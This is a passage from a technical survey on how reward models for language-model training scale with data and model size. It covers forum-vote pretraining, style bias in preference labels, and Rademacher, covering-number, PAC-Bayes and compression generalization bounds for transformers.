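None of the 12 test sets comes from StackExchange, so the sweep's results depend on both how well the models learned forum votes and how well those votes transfer to other labels. On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy rose with both data and model size, so the flat curves on subjective tests don't show that the models had stopped learning the preferences they were trained on.

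Training loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, except that the largest model's loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, while its gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. Smooth scaling curves don't predict such drops, but this one happened in a single run, so we can't tell whether it would happen again.

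### Style preferences as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective labels favor certain styles, particularly long, heavily formatted responses. During training, their reward models came to rely less on length and formatting when predicting StackExchange votes. A model that relies less on length could lose accuracy on labels that favor longer responses, even as it gets better at judging content.

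To separate the two, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts each label from

α D + β · Z,

where D is the difference between the two reward scores and Z contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. They compared the loss of this regression with the loss when β is zero. If labels favor long responses and the reward model doesn't, the style terms make up the difference.

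Style control made a large difference for the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, and the difference grew with training data and model size. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels but still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Style control did not produce a downward trend with more training data, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

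The HelpSteer2 results suggest that style isn't the complete explanation. Style control barely changed the loss on these expert labels, yet more forum data didn't lower it. Experts and StackExchange voters may differ in what they value besides style, or label noise may hide the improvement. Wang and colleagues mention both possibilities for subjective labels in general, but controlled only for length and formatting.

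A separate experiment supports the style explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues used reward models from different stages of training to pick the best of 256 responses, then had AI judges grade the chosen responses on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction and where longer responses tend to score higher, the largest model did best after only 0.6 million pairs.

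### Accuracy on human votes after fine-tuning

Forum training was more useful for predicting human votes than the flat loss curves suggest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, with and without forum training beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on PPE-Human, the Chatbot Arena part of LMArena's benchmark, with style-controlled results in parentheses.

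| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B after WorldPM | 72B | 72B after WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 62.1 (63.3) | 63.8 (64.9) | 62.2 (64.8) | 65.5 (66.7) |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 60.9 (63.2) | 61.6 (63.9) | 62.1 (65.1) | 64.5 (66.9) |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 65.5 (66.2) | 66.0 (66.8) | 67.6 (68.1) | 68.3 (68.9) |

Forum training helped in every case, especially where labels were scarce. For the larger model, the gain without style control was 3.3 points with 7,000 comparisons and 0.7 points with 800,000. Anthropic had seen the same pattern with much smaller datasets. The models evidently learned something relevant to human votes from forum training, even though their scores before fine-tuning didn't show it.

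Ten times as many parameters added only 0.2 to 3.1 points, or at most about 0.9 points per doubling. That is at most about half the rate in the summarization study, where the test comparisons came from the same source as the training data.

Larger models sometimes did worse. After fine-tuning on the RLHFlow data, and with style control, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on a harmlessness test and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 60.5%. Without style control, the larger model scored about 3 points lower than the smaller one.

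More data from a different source can also be less useful. On PPE-Human without style control, both model sizes did worse after fine-tuning on the 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons than on the 7,000 from HelpSteer2, with or without forum training. With style control, UltraFeedback gave better results only for the larger model, and by less than half a point. A bound that depends on the number of comparisons, n, but not on their source would predict better results from UltraFeedback.

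*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) varied the amount of training data taken from each of four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For most datasets, more data did not improve accuracy on most tasks. It sometimes reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a broader benchmark that may differ from the training data. The paper contrasts the summarization study, in which accuracy rose 1.1 points per doubling of data, with another project, in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples.

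### A power law without human labels

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to a different kind of pre-training, called POLAR. Their model reads a prompt and two responses, and learns to give a higher score when both responses come from the same language model. Pre-training requires no human labels, so the researchers could generate as much data as they needed. They used human rankings only for fine-tuning.

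They trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens of text. With S for the number of parameters and F for the amount of computation, the fitted curves for held-out loss were

L = 0.9 · S^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · F^(−0.0342).

The first formula explains 98.9% of the variation in loss between models, and the second explains 99.1%. Their exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 2.9%, and halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

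Loss fell steadily, but accuracy at predicting preferences did not show a matching improvement. After fine-tuning on human rankings, models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well. On science and engineering questions, the smaller model beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 points and the larger by 26.2. The larger model gave better results when Dou and colleagues used the two to train other language models. A version of Llama 3.1, for example, averaged 56.3 over 20 benchmarks when trained with the larger reward model and 52.7 with the smaller.

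### Sweeps from 2026

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) extended these sweeps to generative reward models, which write a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of stories labeled by a 32-billion-parameter model. The labeling model had learned from Reddit votes and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

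At every size, models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than models that answered directly. The two groups were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 59.7% at the start of training to 71.5% after 200 steps and 82.3% after 300. More than a third of the improvement came between steps 200 and 250, so the learning curve was far from log-linear.

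Accuracy also depended heavily on the training method. In a separate comparison at the same model size, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts reached 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's written reasoning reached 64.7%. A bound that depends only on n and the number of parameters can't distinguish these two cases. Raychev and colleagues compared versions of a reward model from different stages of the same run and found that the most accurate one was not always the best for training a language model.

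Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons, n, from 600 to 300,000, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest gold reward that optimization could reach, not held-out accuracy. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation, one proportional to log n explained 99.0%, and one proportional to √n explained 80.3%. Returns to data clearly diminish, but the two logarithmic fits are too close to tell which curve is right. The sweep added prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. This is an extreme case of clustering, which makes n comparisons less informative than n independent draws.

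### Falling loss with flat accuracy

Loss can follow a power law while accuracy stays flat, because shrinking a wrong score difference lowers the loss even if the pair stays in the wrong order. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly and 30 wrongly, with a score difference of one point in every pair. Its loss is 0.61 nats. If more training shrinks the differences in the wrongly ranked pairs to 0.2 points, the loss falls to 0.46 nats and accuracy stays at 70%. The loss can keep falling smoothly in this way for a long time before any pair changes order.

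Accuracy can also be flat because a test is too easy or too small. On RewardBench's chat questions, all of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored above 96%, which leaves little room to improve. With 1,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so a gain of 1.1 points from doubling the data would be hard to detect.

The explanation is simpler for POLAR, because its loss and accuracy measure performance on different tasks. The power law describes how well a model can tell whether two responses have the same source, while the accuracy measures how well it predicts people's preferences after fine-tuning. The model sizes don't overlap either, as the largest model in the fitted curve has 1 billion parameters and the smallest in the preference tests has 1.8 billion.

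### Fitted and extrapolated floors

Researchers sometimes use scaling curves to estimate the lowest loss a reward model could reach. In the formula L = E + B · n^(−b), this floor is E, which they fit along with B and b. Dou and colleagues' formulas have no such constant, so they imply that the loss eventually goes to zero. That can't be literally true, since two language models will sometimes write responses that nobody could tell apart. Any practical floor taken from such a formula is an extrapolation to a much larger model that nobody has trained.

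Good fits don't show which kind of formula is correct. If S counts individual parameters, Dou and colleagues' curve falls from 0.424 nats at 50 million parameters to 0.373 at 1 billion. A second curve with a floor of 0.30 nats, chosen to match the first at both ends of that range, stays within 0.003 nats of it throughout. The two diverge at larger sizes because the first curve has no floor, and it drops below 0.30 nats at about 170 billion parameters.

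The floor fitted to a learning curve can differ from the irreducible loss caused by annotator disagreement, even when the floor is estimated well. If researchers vary only the amount of data, the curve levels off at the best loss that their model size and training method can reach, which includes an approximation gap. If the test labels come from a different source than the training labels, the floor also includes the effect of that difference. Repeated labels on the same pairs provide a separate check that doesn't depend on the shape of a learning curve.

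### What a theory would have to predict

- In Gao and colleagues' setup, held-out loss stays near chance up to about 2,000 comparisons regardless of model size, then falls faster for larger models.
- On summary comparisons from the same source as the training data, accuracy rises by about 1 point per doubling of data and 2 points per doubling of model size.
- Pre-training on forum data reduces the number of labels needed. With 500 comparisons, it helps only models above about 1 billion parameters.
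- More forum data lowers the loss on flawed responses at every model size, lowers it on all the right-or-wrong tests only for the largest model, and doesn't lower it on subjective preferences.
- The source of the comparisons and the training method can matter more than a tenfold change in the amount of data or the size of the model.

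## Bounds from weight norms and covering numbers

The countable-class bound requires a list of possible models with a prior probability for each. A network's weights can vary continuously, so norm-based bounds replace the list with a limit on the size of the weights. A network with small weights can't change its score sharply when its input changes slightly, which reduces the number of meaningfully different models that training can produce. Most of the theorems below cover transformers, the architecture behind modern language models and the reward models built from them.

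### Rademacher complexity

If coin flips replace the labels in a training set, a flexible class of models can still fit many of them and a rigid class can't. Rademacher complexity measures this ability. For a class F of functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ, it is

Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E averages over the coin flips. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because the random signs cancel on average. A class whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and can match every pattern of signs has a complexity of 1.

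Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give the standard link to generalization. If the loss is at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class has a generalization gap of at most

2 Rad(loss class) + 4c √(2 log(4/δ) / n).

For each model, the loss class contains the function that maps a comparison to the model's loss on it. With 100,000 comparisons, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 3.7 percentage points, so whether the bound is useful depends on the first term.

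### From scores to comparisons

To apply this link to reward models, let R be a class of reward functions r(x, y), and let F be the class of score differences r(x, y) − r(x, y′), where y is the preferred response. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and reversing every random sign leaves the average unchanged, so

Rad(F) ≤ Rad(R on preferred responses) + Rad(R on rejected responses).

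Taking score differences therefore at most doubles the complexity.

The log-loss doesn't increase the bound further. Its slope as a function of the score difference always lies between −1 and 0, so a one-point change in the difference changes the loss by at most one nat. This makes the loss 1-Lipschitz, and by Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a 1-Lipschitz function to every member of a class can't increase the class's Rademacher complexity. Multiplying a bound for a class of scoring networks by 2 therefore gives a bound for the reward models' log-loss.

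Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the contraction step to prove a theorem about reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest training log-loss has a population log-loss that exceeds the lowest in its class by at most

4 Rad(F) + C √((2/n) log(2/δ)),

where C is the largest possible log-loss. If scores lie between −5 and 5, then C is about 10 nats, and with 100,000 comparisons the second term is 0.09 nats. The theorem compares the trained model only with other models in its class, so it doesn't cover the error that even the best of them would make. It also assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the training data, an assumption the paper relaxes in a second theorem with importance weighting.

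Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, prove a similar bound for reward models trained partly on machine-made labels. Their comparisons are between short stretches of a simulated robot's behavior. Reward models trained on 100 labeled comparisons label further pairs, and the method keeps only pairs on which these models are confident and agree with each other. The population loss is at most

training loss + ηΩ + 4 Rad(loss class) + 3 √(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

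where n counts both kinds of labels, η is the share of machine-made labels that are wrong and Ω is the largest possible loss. More machine-made labels shrink the last term but leave ηΩ unchanged. If 10% of them are wrong and the loss can reach 2 nats, ηΩ adds 0.2 nats. The last term is also optimistic, because it treats the machine-made labels as independent draws even though they come from models fitted to the same 100 human labels.

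A bound on log-loss guarantees little about pairwise accuracy when labels are noisy. Every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69 nats, so the error rate is at most the population log-loss divided by 0.69. Guaranteeing an error below 50% would therefore require a log-loss below 0.35 nats, but the minimum is 0.37 nats when annotators agree 73% of the time. A useful accuracy guarantee for such labels needs another loss, such as one that also penalizes correctly ordered pairs with small score differences. If the required difference is less than one point, that loss is steeper than the log-loss, which increases the complexity term.

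### Covering numbers

Neither theorem about reward models puts a number on the Rademacher term. Theorists usually estimate it with covering numbers. The covering number K(ε) is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in the class stays within ε of a member of the set on all training inputs. Its logarithm plays the role that log M plays in the finite-class bound. Dudley's integral combines the covering numbers at all scales:

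Rad(F) ≤ c · min over a ≥ 0 of [ a + ∫ₐ^∞ √(log K(ε) / n) dε ],

where c is a constant.

If the norms of the weights are limited, log K(ε) is typically A/ε², where A depends on the norms, and the Rademacher complexity is about √(A/n) log n. If the number of free parameters P is limited instead, log K(ε) grows only like P log(1/ε), and the complexity is about √(P/n). Trauger and Tewari point out that parameter-counting bounds can be vacuous for networks with many more parameters than training examples, whereas norm-based bounds can still be informative if the norms are reasonable.

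### Bounds for transformers

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, bound the covering numbers of transformers that, like reward models, turn the internal state at one token into a single number. For a network with L layers, their result is roughly

A ≈ S^O(L) · d² · B² · C² · log(nT).

Here d is the width of the network, T is the number of tokens in the input, B is the norm of the final linear layer and C is the length of the longest column in any weight matrix. S is the largest spectral norm, which is the most that any of the matrices can stretch a vector. O(L) means that the exponent is proportional to the number of layers.

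Response length barely affects this bound. Attention averages over tokens with weights that add up to 1, so the error in the output depends on the worst error at any one token, not the sum over all tokens. With 100,000 comparisons, lengthening responses from 500 to 4,000 tokens raises the bound by about 6%.

Trauger and Tewari removed the bound's dependence on the input length T by limiting the sum of the absolute values of all entries in a matrix. They tested the prediction by training a one-layer transformer on 300 examples of a simulated task, with inputs of 20 to 200 tokens. Neither the generalization gap nor the total size of the weights showed a trend with length. This supports the prediction that the gap doesn't grow with length, but doesn't test how close the bound's value is to the actual gap.

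Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, added limits on the rank of the matrices for one-layer transformers. A d × d matrix of rank k has k(2d − k) free parameters, and the logarithm of the covering number for a set of such matrices is at most that parameter count times a term in log(1/ε). Using the smaller of the norm and rank estimates at each scale ε removes the extra factor of log n, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n.

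Rank matters for reward models because developers often fine-tune a language model by adding a low-rank update to each matrix. The original matrix is fixed, so covering the possible updates is enough to cover the possible sums. But even a rank-16 update to one matrix of width 4,096 has about 131,000 free parameters, more than the number of comparisons in many preference datasets.

In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) state a faster rate of 1/n for the excess risk of both single-layer and multilayer transformers. They use offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of each function's values. Their norm-based result mistakenly takes the logarithm of a formula from Trauger and Tewari that is already the logarithm of a covering number. Without the second logarithm, their general inequality gives a rate of about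 n^(−1/3), which is slower than 1/√n. Their rank-based result can keep the 1/n rate up to logarithmic factors, but its covering estimate lacks the factor of d that appears in Truong's current theorem.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) lets the analyst choose a complexity measure for each weight matrix after training by setting a number p between 0 and 2. The measure is the matrix's rank at p = 0 and the sum of its squared entries at p = 2. Intermediate values suit matrices with a few large singular values and many small ones. Smaller values of p weaken the bound's exponential dependence on depth, which disappears at p = 0.

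| Source | What the bound controls | Architecture | Stated rate in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Spectral norms and longest columns | One or many layers | 1/√n, times logarithms |
| Trauger and Tewari | Sums of absolute values; spectral norms as well for many layers | One or many layers | 1/√n, times logarithms |
| Truong | Norms and ranks | One layer | 1/√n |
| Li and colleagues | Norms or ranks | One or many layers | 1/n |
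| Sakai and Imaizumi | Spectral norms and singular values | Many layers, one attention head each | 1/√n, times logarithms |

Theorists of preference learning who need a concrete complexity term may use a network much smaller than a real reward model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for example, illustrates its theory with Edelman and colleagues' bound for a single attention head.

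### Thirty-two layers and 100,000 comparisons

Depth is the main reason that norm-based bounds become so large. An error in the first layer passes through all later layers, and each layer can magnify it. In the multi-layer theorem by Trauger and Tewari, the magnification per layer is at most

L_σ · B_c · B_v · (1 + 4B_QK),

where L_σ is the steepest slope of the activation function and the other symbols are limits on the spectral norms of the layer's three weight matrices. If all of them equal 1, the factor is 5. In a network with 32 layers, an error in the first layer passes through 31 others, so the product is 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹. Dividing by √100,000 leaves about 10¹⁹, whereas a gap in pairwise error can't exceed 1.

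The next table repeats the calculation with smaller factors. It leaves out everything in the bound except the product and √n.

| Factor per layer | Product over 31 layers | Bound at n = 100,000 | Comparisons needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 285 | 0.9 | 81,000 |
| 1.5 | 290,000 | 910 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁹ | 7 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁴³ |

Edelman and colleagues note that the bound need not depend exponentially on depth if all spectral norms are at most 1 and the activation's slope never exceeds 1. In Trauger and Tewari's explicit formula, however, norms of 1 still give a factor of 5, so the norms would have to be considerably smaller to avoid this dependence.

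Using a shallow network would not solve the problem, because the omitted terms are also large. In a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a spectral norm of 1, the absolute values of the entries sum to about 100,000. Trauger and Tewari's one-layer bound includes this sum divided by √100,000, which is a factor of about 330.

Sakai and Imaizumi's bound is far smaller. If the analyst limits only the spectral norms, its main factor is d√L. For 32 layers of width 4,096 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is then about 73, before constants and logarithms. If every matrix, or every fine-tuning update, has rank 64, the bound falls to about 9. At that rank it would reach 1 with about 8 million comparisons, which is within the range of the forum data in *WorldPM* but far more than human annotators usually supply. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute values of their bounds to be vacuous at the sizes they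 examined.

### Predicted slopes and measured ones

If the norms stay constant, most of these bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of about 3.3 points from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is roughly compatible with this rate if the error that more data could remove fell from 5.1 to 1.8 points. The three doublings would then add 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 points, whereas the fitted trend adds 1.1 each time. Differences that small are hard to measure, so the study doesn't settle whether the rate holds.

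Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main factors of their bound and of Edelman and colleagues' bound for published versions of the language model BERT, which vary in depth and width. Both factors grew with model size, though Sakai and Imaizumi's grew more slowly. For every matrix in every version, the best choice was p = 0, the measure based on rank. With p = 0, the worst-case factor d√L is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so the sharpest of these bounds behaves like the parameter-counting bounds that norm-based bounds were meant to improve on.

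In the summarization study, the largest reward model had about 80 times as many parameters as the smallest. A bound proportional to the square root of parameter count would be about nine times as large for the largest model, yet its held-out accuracy was about 11 points higher. A developer who chose the model size with the smallest bound would therefore have picked the least accurate model. The bound could still hold, because a larger model may also fit its training data better.

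### Whether norms track generalization

The 1/√n prediction also depends on the norms not growing with the dataset. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that when they trained image classifiers on more examples, the weights moved further from their starting values. As a result, several norm-based bounds increased with n while the test error fell. Developers rarely report such norms for reward models, so we don't know whether the same thing happens there.

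Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a limit that applies whichever norm is used. All the 1/√n bounds above rely on uniform convergence, which requires training and population loss to be close for every model in a class at once. They constructed classification problems in which gradient descent finds a model with almost no test error, yet the tightest uniform convergence bound is close to 1, even if the class contains only models that gradient descent is likely to produce. The bound is this loose because each trained model does badly on some unusual dataset tailored to it, and a uniform bound has to account for that dataset.

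*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested whether norms at least rank networks correctly, by comparing about 40 measures with the observed generalization gaps of more than 10,000 image classifiers trained with different settings. Many norm-based measures correlated poorly with generalization, and some, including measures built from products of spectral norms, correlated negatively. Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed did better.

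Averaging over many networks can hide cases where a generalization measure fails. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues changed one training setting at a time and examined each measure's worst results. No measure reliably predicted whether generalization would improve or worsen for every setting. A measure that works when the width changes may therefore fail when the learning rate changes.

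The impossibility theorem by Gastpar and colleagues explains part of this pattern, because it applies to bounds that depend only on the training data and the trained model, as norm-based bounds do. It does not settle whether some norm works well for preference data in particular.

### Defenses of uniform convergence

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) applies uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained model. It bounds the substitute's generalization gap and then adds the difference in loss between the two models. This avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's objection when a suitable substitute exists, but someone has to find one for each kind of network.

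In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) bound the error of the trained model itself, but apply uniform convergence only to models that fit the training data perfectly. This narrower bound correctly shows that the error approaches its minimum in a linear regression problem where uniform convergence over all models of similar norm fails. The result doesn't apply directly to reward models trained for a single pass over noisy comparisons, because they usually don't fit all their labels.

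One remedy for fine-tuned models is to measure how far the weights have moved from their pretrained values instead of how large they are. A large pretrained model may need only a small change to learn a preference, so a bound based on this distance could become tighter as models grow. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues derived a bound of this type for two-layer networks, using the distance from the random starting weights. In their experiments, the bound decreased as the networks became wider.

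*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) proved a Rademacher bound for deeper networks in which the distance from the pretrained weights replaces part of the complexity term. Limiting that distance during training also improved the accuracy of fine-tuned image classifiers. But the bound still multiplies the distance by a product of the layers' norms. To cancel a factor of 10¹⁹, fine-tuning would have to change the weights by less than one part in 10¹⁹, far too little for a 16-bit number to record. Compression bounds avoid the product because they depend on the number of bits needed to describe the change, regardless of how much later layers magnify it.

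## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds computed on real models

Researchers have computed compression bounds for language models and safety classifiers, and the tightest are within two percentage points of the measured error. These models differ from Bradley–Terry reward models in ways that affect how well the results carry over.

### From a prior to a file size

Of the two distributions that a PAC-Bayes bound compares, the one fixed in advance is the prior P. The one chosen after training is the posterior Q, which usually concentrates on models that fit the data well. In the classic version, which Lamb and colleagues restate, every Q satisfies the following at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

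R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / (2n) ).

R(Q) is the expected error of a model drawn at random from Q, and R̂(Q) is its average error on the training data. KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from the prior P, which grows as training moves Q away from P.

If the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.3 nats to the divergence, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats. The divergence can therefore stay small if the network still works when its weights vary at random. But the guarantee then covers a randomly perturbed network rather than the one the developer deploys.

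Compression bounds avoid this problem by putting all of Q's probability on one model h. The divergence then equals log 1/P(h), and the result is the countable-class bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. The prior gives each model a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the size of its file in bits. If no valid file is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they form a valid prior. Each bit in the file adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the complexity term.

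The file must contain everything that depended on the comparisons, including the trained weights, the random seed and the choice among settings. Choosing the best of 1,000 configurations adds 10 bits. The file can leave out the pretrained model only if that model is independent of the comparisons. This condition fails if a public preference dataset is in the pretraining data.

### A budget of 2,900 bits

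With 100,000 comparisons, the simple bound limits the gap in pairwise error to 10 points if the complexity term is at most 2 × 100,000 × 0.1², or 2,000 nats. The 95% confidence level uses 3 of these, and recording the file's length uses about 16. That leaves about 2,900 bits for the file itself, roughly the size of four short sentences of plain text. Limiting the gap to 5 points leaves only about 700 bits.

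The table applies the same formula to four descriptions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the base model. The adapter sizes come from Lamb and colleagues' safety judges.

| What the file describes | Bits | Bound on the gap with 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits each | 14 billion | 22,000 points |
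| A rank-1 LoRA adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model | 810,000 | 168 points |
| A LoRA-XS adapter for the same model | 2,600 | 9.5 points |
| A LoRA-GT adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model | 80 | 1.8 points |

LoRA is the standard low-rank fine-tuning method, and the other two are much smaller variants. The last row leaves out the random seed and some bookkeeping, which would add about 0.1 points. A developer would need about 490 billion comparisons to bring the first row down to 10 points.

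### Documents as data points

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one independent example because the tokens in a text depend on one another. For an ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 70.8 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.6 from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

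Training the model with a method called SubLoRA shrank the description. SubLoRA learns a single vector of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into low-rank updates to the randomly initialized weights. A seed regenerates both the initial weights and the random matrix, so the file needs to contain only the rounded vector and a few settings. The bound fell to 12.1 bits per token. The bound on next-token prediction error was 96.4%, compared with an error of 99.99% for random guessing.

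The SubLoRA model had a loss of 10.5 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary model, and often generated ungrammatical sentences.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to reward modeling, because each example has only one label. The researchers used SubLoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 to decide whether two questions have the same meaning and, separately, whether a sentence is grammatical. They obtained error bounds of 35.3% and 38.9% when starting from a pretrained model. Starting from random weights gave bounds of 71.7% and 53.4%, both worse than guessing. Pretraining therefore lowered the bounds, and it did so without enlarging the file.

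### Tokens as data points

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token as an example, because treating each document as a single example wastes most of the data. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each term in a sequence to depend on earlier ones. On a dataset with 1.2 trillion tokens, the complexity term became small enough to give non-vacuous bounds for published LLaMA2 models that others had compressed only by rounding to 2 bits per weight.

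| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models generate good text, unlike the ones trained with SubLoRA. But the bound gets worse as the models get larger, even though the larger models fit the data better. At 2 bits per weight, the complexity term for next-token error is about 6 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Subtracting this term from each bound suggests that the largest model's training error was only about 3 points lower than the smallest model's, which is too little to offset the larger complexity term.

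The guarantee also covers less than ordinary held-out accuracy, because it bounds the average loss on newly sampled next tokens for contexts in the dataset and doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these tokens well still requires generalization, because many different words can follow most contexts. They approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

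They also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by simple rules and some random, and then compressed the models by rounding their weights more and more coarsely. The models forgot the random sequences much faster than the rule-generated ones. Strong compression may likewise remove memorized label noise from a reward model before it removes general patterns, but the experiment did not include reward models.

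### A bound that improves with scale

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by using the measured variation in the loss. Let κ be the complexity per token, which is approximately

κ = (parameters / tokens) × bits per parameter × log 2.

Their bound is then

test loss ≤ training loss + κ log V + Σ√κ + √(2κ) + quantization gap,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The test loss is that of a rounded and smoothed version of the model, again averaged over contexts from the training data. The researchers give an example with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, so κ is about 1/9.

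| Term | Origin | Value (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| κ log V | Complexity times the loss of uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√κ | Variation of the loss from token to token (Σ about 0.1) | 0.03 |
| √(2κ) | Mixing predictions with a uniform guess to cap the loss | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Increase in training loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound on test loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for guessing. The leading term in the earlier token-level bound is proportional to √κ instead of κ, and with the same numbers that term would be at least 2.6 nats.

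The researchers evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights to 4 bits failed. For the others, they chose checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Both the bound and the measured loss improved with model size.

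However, most of the complexity penalty did not shrink. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a fixed number of bits, κ is constant, so κ log V and √(2κ) are also constant. The improvement came from the training loss and the two smallest terms in the table.

A second way of measuring complexity gives a penalty that does shrink. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token in a code based on the current model, and both then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained model, and the total code length equals the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the code length of the same data under the finished model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

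For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the parameter count, so information per token fell. At Pythia's sizes, the resulting bounds were looser than those from counting bits, but extrapolation suggests that the new estimate becomes smaller than the bit count at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

### One label per comparison

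The gain from counting tokens does not carry over to reward models. A 1,000-token document lets us check 1,000 of a language model's predictions. A comparison may contain as many tokens, but they are all input and the annotator adds only one label, so n remains the number of comparisons.

Collecting several labels per pair helps only if a weaker guarantee is acceptable. If five annotators label each of 20,000 pairs, a bound like the token-level one can count 100,000 labels. However, it then covers only new annotators judging the same 20,000 pairs, while held-out accuracy is usually measured on new pairs.

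The favorable scaling in Finzi and colleagues' bound also depends on having more data for larger models, but choosing a larger base model for a reward model doesn't increase the number of preference labels. Their models have one parameter for every 20 tokens. A reward model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons has 70,000 parameters per label, about 1.4 million times their ratio of parameters to tokens.

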